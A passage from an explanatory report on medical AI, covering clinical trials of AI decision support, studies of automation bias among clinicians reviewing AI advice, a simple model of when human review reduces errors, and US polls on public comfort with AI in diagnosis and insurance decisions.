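Trials in real care can show whether patients benefit. The largest trial of a chatbot-style AI took place at 16 clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya. Between April and July 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an AI tool (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own. The tool, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, read the officers' notes during each visit and raised a red alert if something looked wrong or harmful.

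Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the 4,654 in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. But the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that AI helped patients recover.

AI did improve the clinical officers' work. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the officer had AI. An earlier study at the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), covered 39,849 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI. Fewer errors did not lead to measurably fewer treatment failures, possibly because only about 2% of patients in each group had one.

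At Penda, AI checks the human's work, the reverse of what Pew's respondents had in mind. The tool can catch things a busy clinician would miss. Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR about an infant whose heart made a whooshing sound. Njeri credits the tool with the discovery of a possible heart defect and says the child "would have just gone home" on any other day, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

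But clinicians often failed to act on the tool's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate in 918. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officers' response unjustified in 716 cases. Too little trust in good advice seems to have been a bigger problem there than overreliance on bad advice.

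The best results in real care come from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A trial of 105,934 women compared this with a system in which AI marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers without raising more false alarms and had 44% less reading to do, The ASCO Post reported.

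Finding more cancers is not always good, because some would never have caused harm. The final analysis therefore counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening. HealthDay (2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 and 93 women in groups of 53,000. These results are enough to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse. AusDoc attributes the whole difference to AI in its headline, but a gap of 11 cases could easily be chance.

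A radiologist still read every mammogram in the AI group. The trial is good evidence for using AI alongside a radiologist, but it cannot show how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught, because no group of women had their scans read by AI alone.

### When the AI is wrong

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of mistake that this bias leads to. A clinician may follow a wrong suggestion despite evidence against it, or may fail to act because the AI raised no alarm. For example, a radiologist might accept an AI's finding that a harmless shadow is cancer, or might skim a scan that the AI scored as low risk and miss a tumor.

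Researchers first studied the problem in aviation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed the problem to people's limited attention. Checking a machine that is nearly always right can seem like a poor use of that attention.

Researchers measure automation bias by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice. A trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, did this with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each diagnosed up to six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. The researchers put errors into three of the six suggestions for half of the physicians. This group scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other group.

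The adjusted difference of 14 points is an average over all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the difference on the altered ones was about 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been even larger.

Dratsch and colleagues found an even larger effect among 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms. They told the radiologists that the suggested ratings came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The results appear in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning:

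| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI was.

Both experiments overstate the harm of wrong advice because they compare it with correct advice, which helps people. A doctor with no AI would probably perform somewhere in between. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below their unaided performance.

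Real AI mistakes also differ from planted ones. A researcher might choose an error that is easy to spot or unusually convincing, and an AI that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases would be a poor product. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used mistakes that an AI model actually made. In the study, 46 physicians answered multiple-choice questions about skin diseases, making 736 decisions in total. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with passages from medical sources and could change their own.

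| Who answered | Wrong answers out of 736 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 215 | 29.2% |
| AI alone (calculated from the study's counts) | 92 | 12.5% |
| Physician after seeing the AI's answer | 128 | 17.4% |

AI made the physicians much more accurate, but their final answers were still less accurate than the AI's own. The physicians caught 31 of its 92 mistakes. In another 67 cases, the AI was right and the physician's final answer was wrong, usually because the physician had started with a wrong answer and kept it.

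The passages from medical sources made the AI's mistakes harder to catch. Chanda and colleagues looked at the 48 cases in which the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in only 8 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one passage supported the AI, compared with 23 of the 25 where they thought none did. The numbers are small, but they are a reason for caution about this common safety feature, since a passage can be about the right disease and still not support the AI's answer.

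Automation bias caused much less harm in a trial of AI for lung pathology. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI, and the AI was wrong in 120. Only 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's mistake. The AI was more accurate than the one in the skin study, and the pathologists could check its answers against the tissue.

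A trial in real care also offers some reassurance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. The researchers checked whether doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments, and could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had received its report from those of doctors who had not. But this doesn't show that the doctors would have caught a mistake, since doctors who barely read the reports would have produced the same result.

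People are also poor judges of whether AI has helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, AI made 65 more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, but they did not seem able to tell whether it had helped or hurt their accuracy. A hospital therefore can't find out whether review works by asking its reviewers.

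### What helps reviewers catch mistakes

A common proposal is to have clinicians make their own judgment before they see the AI's answer, because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see.

The evidence for having physicians judge a case before they see the AI's answer is limited. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who judged first did no better overall, and on the final diagnosis and next steps they scored 8.9 points lower than those who saw the AI first. If the AI is usually right, staying close to its answer would raise scores. The trial did not include deliberate errors, so it doesn't show which order is better when the AI is wrong. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians judged first and still gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI disagreed and was wrong.

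Judging first also leaves a record of disagreements. If the doctor's first answer differs from the AI's, a hospital can ask a second doctor to look at the case.

The AI's answer also needs to be independent of the physician's. Everett and colleagues compared the physician's three initial diagnoses with the AI's list in a sample of 58 cases. The AI's list contained all three in 48% of cases when it had been given the physician's answer first, compared with 3% when it had not. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) is about the same problem. If a doctor types "I think this is pneumonia" and the AI agrees, the doctor may take that as a second opinion even though the AI is mostly repeating the doctor's own.

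Reviewers also need enough time. In the AMIE study, doctors said in 16 of 60 post-visit surveys that they'd had no chance to read the AI's conversation or summary. People are more likely to defer to AI when its answer is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A reviewer who has to search 200 pages of records for one blood test may trust the AI instead, so software that shows the test result could help as much as extra time.

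But time spent checking reduces the savings from AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial in which physicians who used GPT-4 made better patient care decisions but took longer.

Accountability might make reviewers more careful. The Pakistani trial's registry entry on Veeva lists haste, fatigue and diffusion of responsibility among the suspected causes of automation bias. Diffusion of responsibility means that people take less care with a shared task because each expects someone else to catch a problem. The trial varied only the quality of the advice, so it can't show how much any of these causes matters. Accountability could also backfire if doctors believe that agreeing with the AI is the safest way to avoid blame.

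Training and explanations are not enough by themselves. The Pakistani physicians had 20 hours of training and still followed bad advice, although untrained physicians might have done worse. *AI Consilium* also describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when they could see which parts of an image the AI had relied on.

### Loss of skill

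A reviewer can only catch mistakes they would recognize without the AI's help. Doctors who rely on AI for years may lose some of their ability to recognize mistakes, and doctors who train with AI may never fully develop it.

The best-known study of the risk that doctors lose skill after they get used to AI is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some clinics use AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues published the observational study, which covered several centers, in 2025. Agweyu and colleagues cite it when they warn that sustained reliance on AI could erode clinicians' skills.

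An observational study cannot settle whether using AI erodes doctors' skill. If doctors find fewer growths without AI than they used to, they may have lost skill, but they may also be seeing healthier patients or working faster. A stronger test would be to randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year and then have all of them examine similar patients without it.

Loss of skill would weaken human review in particular, because a hospital might see good results for years while its doctors became less and less able to notice when the AI failed. The loss would matter less if the AI were always available and nearly always right.

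### When review lowers the number of errors

Whether review reduces errors depends on three numbers:

- *e*, the share of cases in which the AI is wrong
- *c*, the share of the AI's mistakes that the reviewer catches and corrects
- *s*, the share of the AI's correct answers that the reviewer spoils by changing them to wrong ones

The error rate after review is

error rate = *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *s*

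Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100 of them. A reviewer who catches half of its mistakes corrects 50. If the reviewer also wrongly changes 2% of the 900 correct answers, that adds 18 mistakes. The total falls from 100 to 68, so review helps.

The table shows what happens with other assumed numbers.

| AI's mistakes in 1,000 cases | Share caught | Share of correct answers spoiled | Mistakes after review | Effect of review |
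|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 2% | 68 | Helps |
| 100 | 20% | 2% | 98 | Almost none |
| 100 | 50% | 10% | 140 | Hurts |
| 300 | 50% | 10% | 220 | Helps |
| 20 | 50% | 2% | 30 | Hurts |
| 20 | 50% | 0.5% | 15 | Helps |

The reviewer in the first row is just as good as the one in the fifth, but helps in one case and hurts in the other. When the AI makes only 20 mistakes, there are few to catch and 980 correct answers to spoil. Review lowers the number of errors only if

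*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*

which is the same as saying that the AI's error rate must be above *s* / (*s* + *c*). For a reviewer who catches 50% of mistakes and spoils 2% of correct answers, the threshold is 0.02 / 0.52, or about 4%. As AI improves, reviewers have to become more careful about overruling it, or their reviews will start to do more harm than good.

In Chanda and colleagues' study, the AI was wrong in 12.5% of cases. The physicians corrected 34% of its mistakes (31 of 92) and changed 10% of its correct answers to wrong ones (67 of 644). By the formula, in every 1,000 cases they would correct 42 of the AI's 125 mistakes and add 91 new ones, for a total of 174. At those rates, review would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong in more than about 24% of cases.

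But unlike usual reviewers, those physicians had already committed to an answer, and many of the spoiled cases came from sticking to it. A doctor who starts from the AI's answer and changes it only for a good reason would probably spoil fewer correct answers, but might also catch fewer mistakes. The Utah pilot can't show how well such reviewers do, because its results include how often physicians disagreed with the AI but not who was right.

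Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. A reviewer who stops 10 dangerous overdoses and causes 20 needless blood tests has increased the number of errors but made patients safer. If a caught mistake would have done *H* units of harm on average, and a spoiled answer does *h* units, review reduces harm when

*e* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *e*) × *s* × *h*

Review is therefore easiest to justify where the AI's mistakes can be severe and a needless correction costs little.

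Reviewing only some cases can also help. Suppose the AI with 100 mistakes flags the 200 cases where its confidence is lowest, and these include 70 of the mistakes. The same reviewer would catch 35 of them and spoil about 3 of the 130 correct answers. That leaves 68 mistakes, the same as reviewing all 1,000 cases, with a fifth of the work. The reviewer could then spend five times as long on each case. The Swedish screening trial used a milder version of this approach, assigning a second radiologist only to the highest-risk scans. But selective review doesn't catch mistakes the AI makes with high confidence, so a hospital would also need to check a random sample of the rest.

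### Insurance reviewers

None of the experiments above tested people who review coverage decisions. The formula applies to these reviewers too, and they are probably prone to automation bias, since researchers have found it in fields as different as aviation and medicine. But their catch rate could be very different from a doctor's.

In one way, human review should work better in insurance. When a person reviews only the denials that AI proposes, as in WISeR, they can overturn denials but can't add new ones. Suppose the AI proposes 100 denials and 30 are wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the wrong ones leaves 15, and even a terrible reviewer can't leave more than 30. If the reviewer overturns a correct denial, the insurer pays for care it didn't have to cover and the patient may undergo an unnecessary procedure, but the mistake doesn't block needed care.

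Several things could make insurance reviewers less likely to catch a mistake:

- They see the patient's file but not the patient, so they may not know about a symptom that the doctor forgot to write down.
- They compare the file with written criteria. If the criteria are too strict, a reviewer can apply them perfectly and still deny care that the patient needs.
- Their employer may save money when they agree with a denial, while a doctor who reviews a scan usually has no such reason to accept the AI's answer.
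- They may have very little time, or may not examine each claim at all, as Cigna's members allege in the PxDx lawsuit.

WISeR's early results in Texas suggest that reviewers don't simply agree with the software, since physicians approved more than half of the requests it had not approved. But the software's confidence may have been low for many of those requests, and people find it easier to disagree with software when its confidence is low. The figures also don't show how many of the remaining denials were wrong.

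An insurer or regulator could measure the catch rate directly by taking requests that independent clinicians agree deserve approval, attaching an AI recommendation to deny them, and mixing them into reviewers' normal work. The share that reviewers approve is the catch rate for wrong denials. To protect patients, the test should use copies of old requests that insurers have already paid. The insurer or regulator could also give some reviewers more time, or hide the recommendation until they have made their own decision, to see which change helps.

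## Do other polls and people's behavior agree with Pew?

In other polls, as in Pew's, people accept AI more readily for paperwork than for diagnosis, and more readily when a clinician has the final say. But the share who are comfortable with AI in their medical care ranges from about a quarter to more than half across polls. Much of that range probably comes from differences in the questions, which suggests that many people don't have a settled opinion. About a third of adults already ask chatbots about their health.

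### Pew's question and Gallup's

Gallup published a survey in November that seems to contradict Pew's. In it, more than half of US adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if a clinician could review and override them (Vaidya, 2026, *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*). In Pew's survey, 60% were uncomfortable with their own doctor using AI.

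| | Pew | Gallup |
|---|---|---|
| What AI does | The doctor uses it for things like diagnoses and treatments | It makes diagnosis or treatment decisions |
| Human check | None mentioned | A clinician can review and override the decisions |
| Comfortable | 30% | More than half |

Gallup's respondents were much more comfortable than Pew's, even though Gallup's question gave AI a bigger role. They had to imagine AI making the decision, while a doctor who "uses" AI, as in Pew's question, might only ask it for ideas. The most likely reason they were more comfortable is that they were told a clinician could override the AI.

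The size of that effect is harder to estimate. *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026) puts the clinicians' figure at 36%, 20 points below the patients', so Gallup's comfortable share was about 56%, or 26 points higher than Pew's 30%. Pew's "not sure" answer could explain up to 10 of those points, if everyone who chose it would otherwise have said "comfortable". The override clause and other differences between the polls, such as who answered and which questions came first, would account for the remaining points, which number at least 16.

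Results within each poll also suggest that the clause matters. *蓋洛普最新民調* (葉, 2026) reports that Gallup's respondents were far less comfortable with AI choosing drugs or reading scans when no clinician was involved. Nearly half said a clinician's involvement would make them much more comfortable, and it mattered more to them than privacy, security or cost. Pew's respondents were also more open to AI when a person reviewed its work.

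The two polls are therefore compatible. The same person could tell Pew they are uncomfortable and Gallup they are comfortable without changing their mind. Either organization could measure the clause's effect by including it for a random half of its respondents.

Other reassurances may work similarly. In *Listening to Patients’ Voices on the Use of AI in Health Care*, 42% of respondents were uncomfortable with AI in healthcare. But 65% were comfortable when the question said AI would use their health data with their consent, and 53% were uncomfortable when it described AI using their data without consent, even with identifying details removed.

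### What clinicians think their patients want

Only 36% of the primary care clinicians in Gallup's survey thought their patients were comfortable with AI-driven decisions. Yesil concludes that clinicians underestimate their patients' comfort and that health systems may delay useful tools as a result.

Clinicians may well underestimate how many of their patients are comfortable, but the 20-point gap doesn't measure by how much, because it compares a share of clinicians (36%) with a share of patients (56%). Even if every clinician knew that 56% of patients were comfortable, some would say "their patients" were comfortable because most are, and others would say they weren't because so many are not. The gap could therefore be large without any clinician being mistaken. A better question would ask clinicians to estimate the percentage of their patients who are comfortable.

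Yesil also reports that 89% of the clinicians had used AI in the past year but only 20% had formal training in it. Patients might worry more about that lack of training than about AI itself. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, a survey of 524 US adults, 94% said that training doctors in AI's limits and errors was at least very important for their trust.

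### Other polls on medical care

A Stanford-led study from the research group ARISE is closer to Pew. It found that about a quarter of Americans were comfortable with healthcare providers using AI (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026, *Your doctor may already be using AI*). Nearly a third were neutral, which leaves a little over 40% uncomfortable. That is much less than Pew's 60%, but Pew did not offer a neutral answer. If most of ARISE's neutral respondents would have chosen "uncomfortable" if forced to choose, the two surveys would largely agree.

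Neutral answers were even more common on less familiar questions. In the same study, 44% were neutral about doctors using AI to produce second opinions, and 40% chose the midpoint when asked whether they trusted AI or clinicians more for health information.

Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center's *Public comfort with AI in health care falls, Ohio State survey finds* (2026) reports that 40% of Americans were comfortable using AI in their healthcare, fewer than in a similar survey in 2024. "Using AI in their healthcare" could include a patient's own use of a chatbot, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Pew's. The decline conflicts with Gallup's survey, which Vaidya says shows patients becoming more comfortable.

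Polls that ask about several tasks put them in much the same order as Pew did. In a Sacred Heart University survey, 40% were comfortable with AI scheduling appointments, 25% with AI diagnosing conditions and 13% with AI in surgical procedures, according to eMarketer's *Consumer trust in AI healthcare slips as familiarity proves key*. United States of Care (2025), a health policy advocacy group, reports higher comfort but a similar order, with 49% comfortable with AI taking notes, 47% with it reviewing scans, 37% with it determining a diagnosis and 33% with it performing surgery.

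The ranking of the tasks is therefore more reliable than the percentage for any one of them. Comfort with AI in diagnosis differs by 12 points between the Sacred Heart and United States of Care figures, and neither question included an assurance that a doctor could overrule the AI.

### Polls on AI and payment

Few polls have asked about AI in insurance. The closest comparison with Pew comes from Wolters Kluwer, which sells software and information to healthcare providers. Its *AI in clinical settings is creating both alignment and tension* reports that 7 in 10 patients were comfortable with AI being part of getting prior authorization.

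This may not contradict Pew's result that 46% want no AI in insurance claims. Doctors' offices obtain prior authorization, so patients could reasonably have pictured AI helping their doctor get a scan approved. That AI would be helping the patient, whereas the AI in Pew's question decides whether the insurer pays. Wolters Kluwer also has a commercial interest in showing that patients welcome AI.

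A healthcare company's press release, published by Healthcare Dive (2026), reports more resistance to AI. More than a third of respondents said no amount of savings would make them accept it for billing support, although 52% were comfortable with it for scheduling. Billing support is not a coverage decision, but in both cases an organization wants to collect money from the patient or avoid paying a claim.

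The table compares these polls with Pew's question about one's own doctor.

| Poll | Sample and date | Question | Result | Sponsor or publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 3,488 adults, June 2026 | Own doctor using AI for things like diagnoses and treatments | 30% comfortable, 60% uncomfortable | Pew Research Center |
| Gallup | Over 5,000 adults, published November 2026 | AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions that a clinician can override | Over half comfortable | Gallup |
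| ARISE | National sample of adults, published October 2026 | Healthcare providers using AI | About a quarter comfortable, nearly a third neutral | Stanford-led research team |
| Ohio State | National survey, published April 2026 | Using AI in one's healthcare | 40% comfortable | Ohio State's medical center |
| Sacred Heart | National survey, 2025 | AI diagnosing health conditions | 25% comfortable | Sacred Heart University |
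| United States of Care | Patients, published August 2025 | AI determining a diagnosis | 37% comfortable | Advocacy group |
| Wolters Kluwer | Patients | AI as part of obtaining prior authorization | 7 in 10 comfortable | Healthcare software company |
| Billing survey | US adults, published May 2026 | AI for billing support | Over a third would not accept it for any savings | Healthcare company |

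No other question in the table describes an insurer using AI to decide whether to pay. Pew's 46% therefore still needs confirmation from a second poll, preferably one that separates approvals from denials.

### Asking chatbots about health

In the same June survey, Pew asked people whether they use AI chatbots for any of eight health-related reasons. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of adults use them for at least one.

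Pew asked only chatbot users the question, and they make up 51% of adults. The table shows Pew's results for those users, along with estimates for all adults, calculated by multiplying each result by 0.51.

| Reason for using a chatbot | Chatbot users | All adults |
|---|---|---|
| Get health information quickly | 55% | 28% |
| Figure out what is causing symptoms | 50% | 25% |
| Get information about treatments | 44% | 22% |
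| Get health information at little or no cost | 43% | 22% |
| Learn more about a diagnosis from a provider | 42% | 21% |
| Help understand lab results | 39% | 20% |
| Get information they're uncomfortable talking about | 35% | 18% |
| Help decide whether to see a provider | 29% | 15% |

One in four adults uses a chatbot for something close to diagnosis, though people are wary of AI doing that kind of task at the doctor's office. Among those who use chatbots for health, about 47% call the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and 5% not too or not at all helpful.

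But people can find a chatbot useful without trusting it very much. In an earlier Pew survey, 48% of users considered chatbots convenient for health information, but only 18% considered them highly accurate, according to Digital Health Insights. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 29% of users were extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, 42% somewhat comfortable, and 26% not too or not at all comfortable.

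The West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America, a partnership between Gallup and a health nonprofit, found a similar mix of use and caution. One in four adults, more than 66 million people, had used AI for health information or advice, according to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026). More than half of recent users said they use it to research questions before or after seeing a doctor. Digital Health Insights reports that only 4% of respondents strongly trusted AI's health advice and 29% somewhat trusted it.

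Estimates of how many people use AI for health vary as much as estimates of comfort. Another Gallup report found that 16% of adults turn to chatbots for medical information, while nearly three-quarters turn to doctors, according to TechTarget. The Ohio State survey found that 51% use AI to make important health decisions without consulting their doctor, which is hard to reconcile with Pew's finding that 34% use chatbots for any of eight health reasons. The Ohio State figure may include people who did this once, or who count minor choices, such as taking a painkiller for a headache, as important decisions.

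Even so, in the Ohio State results, 51% make such decisions with AI and only 40% are comfortable using it in their healthcare, which implies that at least 11% use it for these decisions without being comfortable. Some of them may not have a doctor they can easily reach. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care.

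### Trust in AI compared with doctors

The Employee Benefit Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies workplace benefits, asked people how much they trust AI or digital health assistants compared with a healthcare provider. In *Nearly Half of Consumers Trust AI as Much as or More Than* (2026), it reported that 45% trust the AI tools at least as much, including 32% who trust the two equally and 13% who trust AI more. The other 55% trust their provider more.

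The institute surveyed 2,001 people online in October and November 2025. All were aged 21 to 64 and had private health insurance, so the sample leaves out the uninsured and nearly everyone on Medicare. The survey's funders included Cigna and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which have an interest in the public accepting AI. The figures are still worth considering, but the headline is more favorable to AI than the detailed results.

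Trust was much lower in an earlier survey of 10,035 people, where only 15% trusted AI to provide a diagnosis at least as much as a human expert, according to The ASCO Post's *Survey Finds Most People Trust AI Less Than Physicians*. At the time, fewer than half had heard of chatbots such as ChatGPT, and fewer than a quarter had used ChatGPT. Growing familiarity may explain some of the difference between that 15% and the institute's 45%. But the earlier question was about diagnosis, while the institute asked about health decisions in general, which could include what to eat.

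The institute also found that half of respondents trust AI's health plan recommendations. They may not trust an insurer's AI to decide a claim, though. A recommendation comes before the customer has bought a plan, and the customer can still choose a different one.

### Why people may accept a chatbot but not an insurer's AI

Suppose a woman with knee pain asks a chatbot what could be wrong, and it suggests torn cartilage. She can ask what else it might be, try a second chatbot, or ignore both and ask her doctor. If the advice is bad, she may lose time or take a needless risk, but she decides what to do with it.

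Now suppose her insurer's AI denies coverage for an MRI scan. She didn't choose the AI, can't ask it questions and may not know it was involved. She also can't ignore its decision unless she can afford the scan herself, and her insurer has a financial reason to refuse.

Someone could use a chatbot every week and still want AI kept out of insurance claims without being inconsistent. They might even use a chatbot to write an insurance appeal. Growing chatbot use is therefore weak evidence that people will accept AI in coverage decisions.

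It is somewhat better evidence about AI in a doctor's office, because the doctor is also trying to help. But there too, a patient may not know what the AI recommended or how much it influenced the doctor. Handler and colleagues found that 88% of Americans thought a healthcare provider would be better than a chatbot at helping them understand their care plan, so many people who consult chatbots must share that view.

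### Experiments on what changes people's minds

Experiments can show which features of medical AI matter to people, because researchers can vary one feature at a time. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent experiment, asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. In the scenario, a booth at a clinic photographs the rash, and AI makes an initial diagnosis.

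Each participant saw six pairs of visits and chose one from each pair. The visits varied at random in how accurate the AI was, whether a clinician was present, who had approved the AI and what data its developers had trained it on. The table shows how much each feature changed the probability that participants chose a visit.

| Feature | Compared with | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 points |
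| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 points |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 points |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 points |
| AI trained on data representative of the US population | No information about the data | 11.9 points |
| Approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Not approved | 11.1 points |
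| Certified by the Mayo Clinic | Not certified | 11.1 points |
| Certified by the local hospital | Not certified | 7.8 points |

Participants chose about 59% of the visits that included a clinician and 41% of those that did not, a difference of 18.4 points.

Bracic and colleagues conclude that the AI's accuracy mattered most, but that depends on which levels of accuracy are compared. The 32.5-point difference is between AI that is worse than a general practitioner and AI that is better than a specialist. Few hospitals would knowingly offer patients AI that is worse than a general practitioner. Compared with AI as good as a general practitioner, better-than-specialist AI adds only 13.4 points (32.5 − 19.1), less than a clinician's presence does.

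The results also give a rough idea of whether people would choose more accurate AI or a clinician's presence if they couldn't have both. If the effects add up, AI that is as good as a general practitioner and used with a clinician present scores 37.5 points (19.1 + 18.4). AI that is better than a specialist but works alone scores 32.5, so people would slightly prefer the less accurate AI with a clinician. This is only an estimate, because Bracic and colleagues did not test whether the effects add up.

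Every visit in the experiment involved AI. The results show what makes one AI visit more attractive than another, but not how many people would have refused AI altogether. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* did offer that choice for a complex diagnosis:

- 63% had the most trust in a doctor working without AI.
- 27% had the most trust in a doctor who diagnoses first and then consults AI.
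- 8% had the most trust in AI that diagnoses first, with a doctor checking.

The last arrangement is close to the one more than half of Gallup's respondents were comfortable with. People can be comfortable with something that is far from their first choice.

Older experiments found that people resisted AI even when it was more accurate. In work by Longoni and Bonezzi, 26% of participants signed up for a diagnosis by AI, compared with 40% for one by a healthcare provider. Most preferred a human even at a higher risk of misdiagnosis, but they were more willing to choose AI if a person made the final decision, according to *Patients’ Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care*. The 2026 polls still show a preference for a human decision, although AI has improved greatly since those experiments.

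A concrete example can also raise support. Some respondents in the survey of 10,035 people were shown an AI tool that helps detect early signs of cervical cancer. This brief exposure seemed to increase trust and excitement, according to TUN's *Most Patients Trust Doctors Over AI, but Welcome Cancer-Detecting Tech*. But most participants were men, who would never need the test, and early cancer detection is among the most appealing uses of medical AI. Pew found a similar pattern in 2022, when 65% wanted AI used to check their own skin for cancer, IT-Online reported.

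No experiment here varied only the stakes. The rash in Bracic and colleagues' study posed a moderate risk, and the researchers expect people's priorities to differ for other conditions. A useful follow-up would repeat the study with a suspected heart attack, and then with an insurance claim.

Pew gave respondents none of the information that mattered in these experiments, such as how accurate the AI was or who had approved it, so they had to guess. Real patients usually have to guess too, which makes Pew's question realistic. But some of the discomfort Pew found could disappear if patients learned that a particular AI was accurate and that a doctor would check it.

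### Should polls limit how AI is used?

Some people think polls like Pew's should set limits on policy. Patients bear the consequences when medical AI fails, and most can't easily go elsewhere. In a Sacred Heart University poll (2025), 83% said patients should be able to opt out of AI-driven care. United States of Care (2024) used a survey of 2,517 adults to argue that voters consider regulating AI in healthcare an important priority.

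Public opinion also matters medically, because even an accurate AI can't help patients who avoid care. Bracic and colleagues warn that patients who distrust AI may turn down AI-based care, or even avoid their current care once AI becomes part of it.

But a government that tried to follow the polls could use Gallup's result to justify letting AI make diagnoses under a doctor's supervision, or Pew's to justify keeping AI away from diagnosis. A limit also has drawbacks for people who were not in the majority. Bracic and colleagues note that a strong preference for having a clinician present limits AI's potential to expand care where clinicians are scarce. Insisting on a doctor makes little difference to someone who lives next to a hospital, but it might leave someone three hours away without a diagnosis.

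Others expect opinion to change as people gain experience with AI, so they would give today's polls little weight. Handler and colleagues describe the many neutral respondents as potentially persuadable. They also found that people who had used AI for healthcare were much more favorable. For example, 37% of users had a lot or a great deal of trust in AI to interpret lab or imaging results, compared with 10% of non-users. Handler and colleagues note that people who already like AI may be more likely to use it.

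The best evidence on change over time gives this view little support so far. In *Trends in perception of generative AI in healthcare by US adult demographics*, Rader, Gertz and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 3,100 adults in May 2023 and a similar number in November 2025. The share who had heard "a lot" about generative AI, the kind that powers chatbots, rose from 27% to 43%, but comfort with primary care led by AI fell by 1 point, well within the margin of error.

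Adults aged 18 to 34 had the largest increase in awareness, 24 points, and their comfort with AI-led primary care fell 8 points. That drop fits Pew's finding that young adults have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on patients' health. Comfort rose 5 points among Republicans and fell 9 points among Democrats, so people's views of medical AI may depend partly on their views of politicians and companies that promote it. ARISE found no significant difference by party, possibly because a single survey can't show opinions changing in opposite directions.

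Rader and colleagues did not directly test the argument about experience, because hearing about AI is different from having a doctor use it to find a tumor. Their questions were also about care led by AI, which people like less than AI under a doctor's supervision. A better test would follow the same patients before and after their clinic starts using AI and compare them with patients at clinics that don't use it.

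Experience could have a different effect on views of AI in insurance. Patients may never learn that AI was involved when it approves a scan within seconds, but they are more likely to ask how the insurer decided, and to tell other people about it, when AI contributes to a denial. People could therefore hear mainly bad things about insurers' AI even if it approved most requests correctly.

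## What the law already requires

US law requires human review of many insurance denials. Medicare Advantage plans, and insurers in several states, must involve a person, often a clinician, before they deny care as medically unnecessary. But state laws don't cover most workers whose employers pay claims themselves, and no state bans AI from insurance claims altogether, as 46% of Pew's respondents wanted. The law places fewer limits on doctors who use AI, and only some states require them to tell patients they use it.

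### What counts as human review

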